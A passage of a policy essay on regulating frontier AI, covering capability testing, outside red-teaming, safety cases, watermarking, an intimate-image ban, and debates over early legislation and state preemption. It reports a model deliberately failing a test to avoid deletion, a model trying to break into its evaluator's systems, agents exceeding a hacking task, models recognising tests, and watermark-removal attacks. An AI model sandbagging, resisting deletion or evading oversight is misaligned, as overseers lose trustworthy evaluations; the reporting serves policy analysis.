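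The two results may be compatible, because the phrase "measures agent behaviour" reveals something about the test's purpose as well as its existence. peralice calls the work "very tentative", and it took only a couple of days. Still, a regulator can't apply a fixed correction to test scores if the size and even the direction of the error differ between models.

Models may also fail tests on purpose. IAPS describes one that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Others cheat to score higher. The UK institute, AISI, once gave a model a hacking task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's testing systems by running code on an outside service, and this set off a security alert. AISI treats its count of detected cheating attempts as a lower bound, since its monitor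 may miss some.

Test methods are still changing. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a hacking test had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk tests of this kind, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design. Most testing could resume by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a statute had required those exact tests before every release, developers would have had to either delay their models or run tests that a government laboratory considered unsafe.

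Capability tests are still useful. A high score, honestly obtained, is good evidence that a model can do something, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it can't. The law could, for example, let a high score trigger safeguards without letting a low score excuse a developer from them. It can also require developers to test, to record how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, and to show the results to a regulator. Article 55 of the AI Act is close to this, since it requires evaluation but doesn't name a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains where each of the company's own methods falls short, which is a good reason not to write any one of them into a statute.

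### Letting outsiders attack the model

The AI Act requires adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, for the most powerful models, but it doesn't require outsiders to do it. The code of practice calls for independent evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

Access is the main point of dispute. Outsiders often get only the access a customer has, which lets them type prompts and read the answers. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this is no longer enough to test for behaviour such as deception, because models can distinguish tests from real use. Apollo's business is testing models, so it has an interest in getting more access, but the evidence that models recognise tests supports its argument.

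OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Under one, six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, with defined limits on what they can see, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised assessors.

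These projects have yet to report, so it isn't known whether embedded assessors find more, but developers and assessors have been able to agree on terms. Apollo is allowed to explain publicly what conditions it worked under and what it couldn't examine, which stops a developer from presenting a narrow review as a full one. A legislature could make terms like these compulsory without deciding how assessors should attack a model, much as company law gives auditors a right to see the accounts. But it shouldn't treat a clean report as proof of safety, because a team that finds nothing in six weeks might have found problems with more time.

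### Writing down why the model is safe

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case for an AI model, the developer might argue that the model can't help with a cyberattack, that safeguards would stop it from helping if it could, or that the developer would notice a failure in time to act. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can challenge each one separately.

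Nuclear plants, offshore platforms and military aircraft have used safety cases for decades, but safety cases don't always help. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that its safety case was full of errors, and that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for so long.

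No AI law discussed here requires a safety case by name, but the EU's code of practice comes close. It asks providers to report why they consider a model's risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Safety cases are a durable format because a developer can rewrite the argument when a test becomes outdated. Supporters like them because they force a company to state the reasoning that a test score alone leaves out.

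The weak point of a safety case is its evidence. If it relies on a low capability score, it has all the weaknesses of that score. Experts also have no agreed way to decide when a safety case's argument is good enough. Legislators could require safety cases now, but if they banned the release of any model without a "sufficient" one, the regulator would have to decide what is sufficient and would need staff able to reject a bad case.

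### Marking content that AI has made

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that it is "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

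The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out the methods. Since no single technique meets all four requirements, signatories generally use two. The first is digitally signed metadata, a tamper-evident note attached to the file. It is precise, but a screenshot removes it. The second is a watermark hidden in the content itself. In text, the system can slightly favour certain words according to a secret pattern, and a detector that knows the pattern counts how often they appear. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Very short text is exempt because it has too few words for the pattern to show.

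Signatories must check that detection survives ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping, printing and scanning, or translation into another language and back. They must also assess deliberate attacks. In a regeneration attack, an attacker adds noise to an image and has another AI model clean it up, which can erase the watermark with little visible change. Researchers had demonstrated this by 2023. A forger can also use a model that doesn't mark its output, so a missing mark doesn't prove that a person made the image.

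The code sets no maximum error rate, and it matters a great deal what a signatory considers low. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 20 of them written by AI, with a detector that catches 95 per cent of AI text and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

20 × 0.95 = 19 correct accusations

980 × 0.01 ≈ 10 false ones

About a third of the accused students would be innocent. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that text detection can mislead, and let providers restrict it to verified experts until it improves. They also found that forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI in unmarked content, was not "mature enough" to meet the Act's requirements, so they made it optional. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories may rely on their own documented tests.

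This is a sensible division between statute and code. If watermarking fails, the experts can revise the code without amending the Act, and a provider can already use another technique if it proves that it works as well. Some risk of lock-in remains. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, says that only one existing technology, C2PA, meets the code's criteria for metadata, although the code doesn't name it. The code was also published less than eight weeks before the duty began, which left little time to build an alternative.

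### A ban that names the outcome

The European Union's new ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images of real people is worded differently from the marking duty. It defines the prohibited result as realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

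A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to produce such material. It also does so if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material without significant technical changes, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding by themselves, list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on complaints. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such material.

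This works because a person can usually recognise the harm by looking at the image and asking whoever appears in it, without having to infer it from a benchmark. The drafters also made allowance for testers, whom the 2013 controls on intrusion software had caught by mistake. The recitals allow people to check whether a system can produce child abuse material, where national law provides a defence.

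The wording is still vague about failure rates. If a generator's safeguards fail once in 10,000 attempts and users make a million attempts, it will produce about 100 illegal images. The recitals call for measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, but don't specify whether 100 is acceptable. Authorities can at least collect the failures and argue about whether the measures were sufficient. With a biological weapon, the first observed failure could be a catastrophe, so a law that specifies only the outcome would also need duties that apply before any failure occurs.

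### What the evidence supports and what it leaves open

The table separates findings from choices that a legislature or regulator would still have to make.

| Requirement | Where it sits now | What the evidence shows | What remains a judgement | What could bind now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | EU and California statutes; EU deadlines in a code | Serious incidents happen, including some that injure nobody | Which near misses count | The duty, deadlines and a wider definition |
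| Security of weights | General duty in EU statute; developers' own frameworks in California | AI agents can break into real companies' systems | Which attackers a developer must resist | A duty to resist a named class of attacker, with inspections |
| Capability testing | Duty in EU statute; methods in a code | Scores change with tries and framing, and tests saturate within months | How much danger a score implies | Testing, records and disclosure, but no pass mark |
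| Outside red-teaming | EU code; voluntary agreements | Developers and assessors can agree on access | How much access and time is enough | Access and the right to publish limits |
| Content marking | Duty in EU statute; methods in a code | Marks help with cooperative providers and can be removed | Acceptable error rates | The general duty, with methods kept in the code |
| Safety cases | No direct duty; similar report in EU code | The format is established elsewhere, but can become paperwork | When an argument is good enough | Writing one and showing it to a regulator |

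The last column is a judgement, and someone more worried about catastrophe could reasonably go further, for example by requiring strong safeguards on every large model, whatever it scores.

### Would binding duties make the measurements better?

Regulation may be the only thing that will produce mature measurements, so waiting for them before regulating may not work. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop. A binding law makes companies work out what an abstract word such as "robust" means for their own product. Authorities and standards bodies collect what the companies learn, and the Commission uses it to revise the rules. Some legal uncertainty is useful here because it gives companies, auditors and officials a reason to negotiate over meaning, and fixing the methods too early would end that negotiation.

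This is a good objection to a strict rule that science must come before law. The marking duty is an example. The Act required marking, so experts wrote the code, which lists attacks and calls for shared benchmarks. But the argument is theoretical and doesn't measure whether the loop produces better tests. It also supports binding duties that leave the methods open, but not a premature pass mark.

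A binding duty can produce years of paperwork without improving measurement if companies keep their test results to themselves and no authority compares them. To collect lessons from testing, the AI Act relies partly on regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under an authority's supervision, but member states have until August 2027 to open their first ones.

### Who will judge the open methods?

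Only someone who could have run the test can judge whether a developer tried hard enough to elicit a dangerous ability. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, had 36 people in its evaluation unit in July 2026, according to Stan.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 32 new models above the EU's computing threshold in 2026. If each received as much attention as Apollo's team is giving OpenAI, six people for four months, the work would take:

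32 × 6 × 4 = 768 person-months, or 64 person-years

At that rate, the whole unit could cover 18 models a year if it did nothing else. Many models won't need such a thorough review, some may never reach the European market, and the Commission can bring in outside experts. But in July the European Union gave the office more work, including supervising many AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the underlying model's maker. The amending regulation says the Commission should give the office enough permanent technical staff, but only in a recital, and subject to the EU's budget.

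The shortage affects the six requirements unequally. A small office can receive incident reports and check that an outside assessor had the promised access. It can't read dozens of safety cases closely enough to find the bad ones, and developers have little reason to write good safety cases if nobody reads them. A legislature that leaves methods open should therefore decide on the regulator's staff when it creates the duty, or apply the duty first to the few developers whose models worry it most.

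## Is it safer to legislate early or to wait?

One reason for a legislature to wait before making safety tests compulsory is that too few people can judge the tests. But waiting is risky too. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a bad law or a missing one would be harder to correct.

### Four reasons to wait

The argument for waiting has four premises:

1. Lawmakers will know more later about what AI can do and how to test it.
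2. A bad law is hard to undo.
3. Existing law can deal with most harms in the meantime.
4. Technical rules depend on standards, and standards depend on science, so a law that comes before both will probably be a bad one.

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, argued for this order in 2024. He hoped it would lead to short laws requiring companies in a given industry to follow the relevant NIST standard. Until then, courts could apply existing law case by case, though he accepted that they are slow and respond only to harms that have at least plausibly happened.

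Lawmakers now know things that would have improved the bills they drafted in 2024. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model four months after the veto. The final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million.

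AI keeps changing while lawmakers learn about it, so waiting for it to settle has no obvious end date. In *A Moving Target*, an essay from July 2025, Leicht describes how the AI Act's drafters aimed first at finished systems and then at general-purpose models, just before developers turned to models that reason for longer. He admits that he can't say what a comprehensive AI law should contain, but he also doubts that anyone would recognise the right moment to write one. Chip purchases don't reveal which method developers will use the chips for, and damage to jobs or safety may become visible only when it is too late to prevent.

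How hard a law is to undo depends on who wants it undone. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Yet Colorado repealed its AI act before it took effect, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties within eight months of the Commission's proposal to do so. Many companies wanted relief in both cases. Tightening a weak law can take far longer, as happened with the American exposure limits.

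Existing law allowed the US government to act without waiting for new legislation when it became alarmed about Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, but the response was clumsy. The Commerce Department's order barred foreign nationals from using the model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from everyone. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) objects that officials improvised with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. According to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Anthropic denied that the technique that prompted the order was dangerous and said that rival models could do the same.

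Existing law is better suited to familiar harms such as fraud. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would still rely on it by default, industry by industry. He is sceptical of proposals to pause "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve the process that builds their successors. Nobody has defined the term clearly enough to say whether a developer who uses a coding agent to improve its training software would violate such a pause.

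Ball himself has moved towards a particular kind of legislation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that statutes on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. According to a summary by SmarterX, Ball proposed in 2026 that government-certified auditors check each laboratory against its own published safety framework. Such audits need not follow his earlier sequence, because an auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises before scientists agree on what makes a model safe.

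His main worry seems unchanged. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he feared "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". He now also has a commercial interest in the question, since he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he would build a policy team at OpenAI.

### Four reasons to act

People who want to legislate early start from different premises:

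1. Some harms are irreversible.
2. Industry practice hardens while lawmakers wait.
3. The political chance to legislate may pass.
4. Evidence about a risk often appears only when the law makes companies disclose it.

In 2024, seventeen researchers wrote that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt "highly committal" policies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), responding to them and others, argues that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to publish, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the fault but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because an opponent could use the documents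 in court.

They propose treating two kinds of rule differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for instance by banning a use, while process rules govern how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register a model or report incidents. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive rules but is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce evidence. They list 15 process measures, including outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine of these fully in place and the United States had one.

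The two camps disagree less than they seem to. The seventeen researchers also called for a registry, red-teaming and incident reporting, without saying what regulators should do about them. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether these measures should be compulsory. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The complaint is relevant, but it doesn't refute the researchers' argument.

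Events in 2026 gave mixed support to the claim about disclosure. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) reports that in the weeks before 24 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. Much of this disclosure was voluntary, so some evidence comes out even when the law doesn't require it, but outsiders still can't tell what a company has left out.

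Compulsory reporting can also miss incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators defined a "serious incident" for AI systems and didn't adapt the definition when they added duties for general-purpose models. Of the harms the definition lists, only serious harm to property or the environment might plausibly fit the break-in at Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues call the risk of giving some companies unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". They are probably right about the paperwork, but a reporting duty that covers the wrong incidents can also reassure people while the important ones go unreported.

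Some harms are plainly irreversible. Nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them, and no later law helps people who have died. None of the disclosed incidents in 2026 was a catastrophe of that kind, so they provide little evidence of how likely one is. Excessive caution can also do permanent damage. Winter and Bullock think that barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution.

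Industry practice has become fixed quickly, partly because legislators wrote it into law. California, New York and Illinois all require safety frameworks much like those that leading developers had invented and were already publishing voluntarily. A federal draft then copied some of California's provisions almost word for word. Bullock cites xAI as an example of the result. It complies with California's act by publishing a minimal framework that describes its practices only in general terms.

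The argument that the chance to legislate would pass has held up worst so far. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and the Trump administration began to take security risks from AI more seriously. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which could bring a federal standard. Opportunities to legislate have kept coming, though they might not have in the states if Congress had agreed to stop states from legislating.

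### The attempts to stop states from legislating

Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to preempt, or override, state AI laws. Supporters want to spare developers from conflicting state rules.

| Date | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Ban on enforcing state AI laws for ten years, later cut to five, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
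| November 2025 | Similar language for the annual defence bill | Republicans dropped it |
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states and withholding some broadband money | In force, but it can't repeal a state law |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act: three years' preemption of state laws on developing models, plus federal duties | Discussion draft |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act: preemption limited to transparency, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | Sponsors are rewriting it |
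| September 2026 | Senate draft with a duty of care, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws | Under negotiation when reported |

The budget version was much weaker by the time it failed, exempting "generally applicable" laws and binding only states that accepted certain broadband funds. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported the second attempt, and *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported its failure. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the June draft, and Stan (2026) covered the Senate bill in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), none of the main attempts to override state laws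 in the year to late November was a statute.

A moratorium is an early and binding decision, even though it may look like waiting. If law is hard to undo, that is as much a reason to avoid a moratorium as to avoid a safety rule. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress would be unlikely either to reverse a broad ban or to follow it with a federal law, which would leave nobody able to act. They also say that in every earlier case, Congress decided how to regulate a new technology before overriding state laws on it. Leicht opposed the moratorium too, although he thought it was too early for comprehensive rules.

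After the moratorium's defeat, LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* predicted that any new moratorium would need some substantive federal policy attached to win enough Democratic senators. The Great American AI Act paired preemption with federal safety provisions. Bullock considered those provisions the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought the draft would do more harm than good as written. Its preemption covered any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, a phrase with no precedent in earlier preemption statutes. It would also have blocked state laws passed from 2027 to 2029, and he feared that the 2026 federal rules could then stay in place indefinitely.

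The three-year limit is an improvement on ten years. In November one of the sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, went further and called for a "floor", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. Someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective.

### What is a revisable rule worth?

Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to choose later, with better information. Waiting has option value because lawmakers can still pass a law next year, but a rule that officials can revise has it too.

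Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that a hazard is severe, in which case a well-aimed early rule would avert a loss of 100. The rule costs 10 either way. There is an even chance that it is misdirected, so that it averts nothing and adds further costs of 20 if nobody can revise it, or 4 if somebody can. If waiting counts as 0, the two versions are worth:

Rigid rule: (0.3 × 0.5 × 100) − 10 − (0.5 × 20) = −5

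Revisable rule: (0.3 × 0.5 × 100) − 10 − (0.5 × 4) = +3

If the hazard has a 0.5 probability of being severe, even the rigid rule is worth having:

(0.5 × 0.5 × 100) − 10 − (0.5 × 20) = +5

The rigid rule is worth adopting if the probability of disaster is above 0.4, and the revisable rule if it is above 0.24. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about adopting a rule because one of them thinks disaster is more likely.

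The example assumes that somebody will revise a misdirected rule, but earlier cases give reason to doubt that. If officials never revised it, the rule would do as much harm as the rigid one. With the hazard at 0.3, the revisable rule is worth passing only if the chance of revision is above 62.5%.

Counting waiting as 0 is also unfair to people who want to wait, because they hope to act later. Suppose that waiting shows lawmakers whether the hazard is severe and how to aim the rule, and that they then have a 40 per cent chance of passing it in time. They pay for the rule only if they need it:

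0.3 × 0.4 × (100 − 10) = 10.8

An early rule also gains from later knowledge, since officials may be able to redirect it in time. With the same 40 per cent chance, it is worth slightly less than waiting:

3 + (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 100) = 9

But if officials can revise a rule faster than legislators can pass one, and so have a 60 per cent chance, the early rule is worth 12. Under these assumptions, the choice depends on whether revising a rule is faster than passing a new statute.

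The example leaves out Casper and colleagues' main point, that an early rule produces information. It also ignores who pays and who benefits. It treats the loss as a number that lawmakers can weigh against compliance costs, which is hard to accept if the loss is a pandemic. Nobody has the data to estimate the probabilities, either.

### Preparing to regulate without regulating much

Winter and Bullock propose a middle course, which they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and build up their ability to regulate well later. The argument rests on four assumptions:

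1. AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
3. Its military uses will make some government oversight inevitable.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

If all four assumptions are true, a government that waits for proof of danger will have to regulate with whatever staff and powers it has at the time. The third assumption separates this position from a preference for leaving AI to the market. It gained support in June 2026, when an administration that had dismissed safety concerns for months took a model off the market.

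The proposals are mostly meant to give governments more information and expertise. Developers would report test results and security measures to the government, publish information that is less sensitive, and later undergo audits. Whistleblowers could report serious dangers even if nobody had broken a law. Governments would pay for better testing and security standards, hire more experts than they currently need, and let agencies define which models or companies the rules cover. Winter and Bullock support almost any amount of public spending on these measures but would impose very little cost on the industry. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

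They also suggest if-then rules, which take effect only when a trigger occurs, such as a model reaching a certain capability. Leicht doubts these would work, because a vague trigger leaves companies uncertain and a developer can manipulate a precise one by making its model underperform on the test. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing at first.

Winter and Bullock deliberately left any large expansion of emergency powers out of their plan. A government that can quickly stop a dangerous model could also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Their example is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which they think the government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies.

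### Powers that officials misuse or never use

Critics say that even modest preparation gives regulators powers and encourages them to look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this objection seriously, but answer that information, expertise and whistleblower protection are hard to abuse and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Truth on the Market, 2026), a reply to Ball, makes a related criticism of broad oversight, arguing that any risk can justify sweeping powers once people treat AI as a single thing to govern rather than as layers that need different measures.

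Supervision by elected politicians protects less well if the president is the one misusing the power. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision strengthened presidential control over agencies. A Lawfare article on the decision suggests giving some control to outside auditors while a federal agency keeps the final check.

The opposite danger is that officials do nothing with their powers. Bullock concedes that the Great American AI Act would depend on the Commerce Department, whose secretary had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. He thinks the law might still be worth having, because a later official could use the powers, or a frightening incident could prompt their use. That is plausible, but until then the public might wrongly assume that officials were using them.

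The FRONTIER Act is meant to guard against both dangers. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way, which would rule out another improvised order like the one in June.

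The bill imposes 180-day deadlines for three sets of regulations to keep officials from delaying. It also requires licensed outside assessors to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, though the Secretary could still decide not to act. Officials could raise the bill's 10^26 computing threshold but not lower it. They could therefore exempt models that had become ordinary, but would need Congress to change the law to cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.
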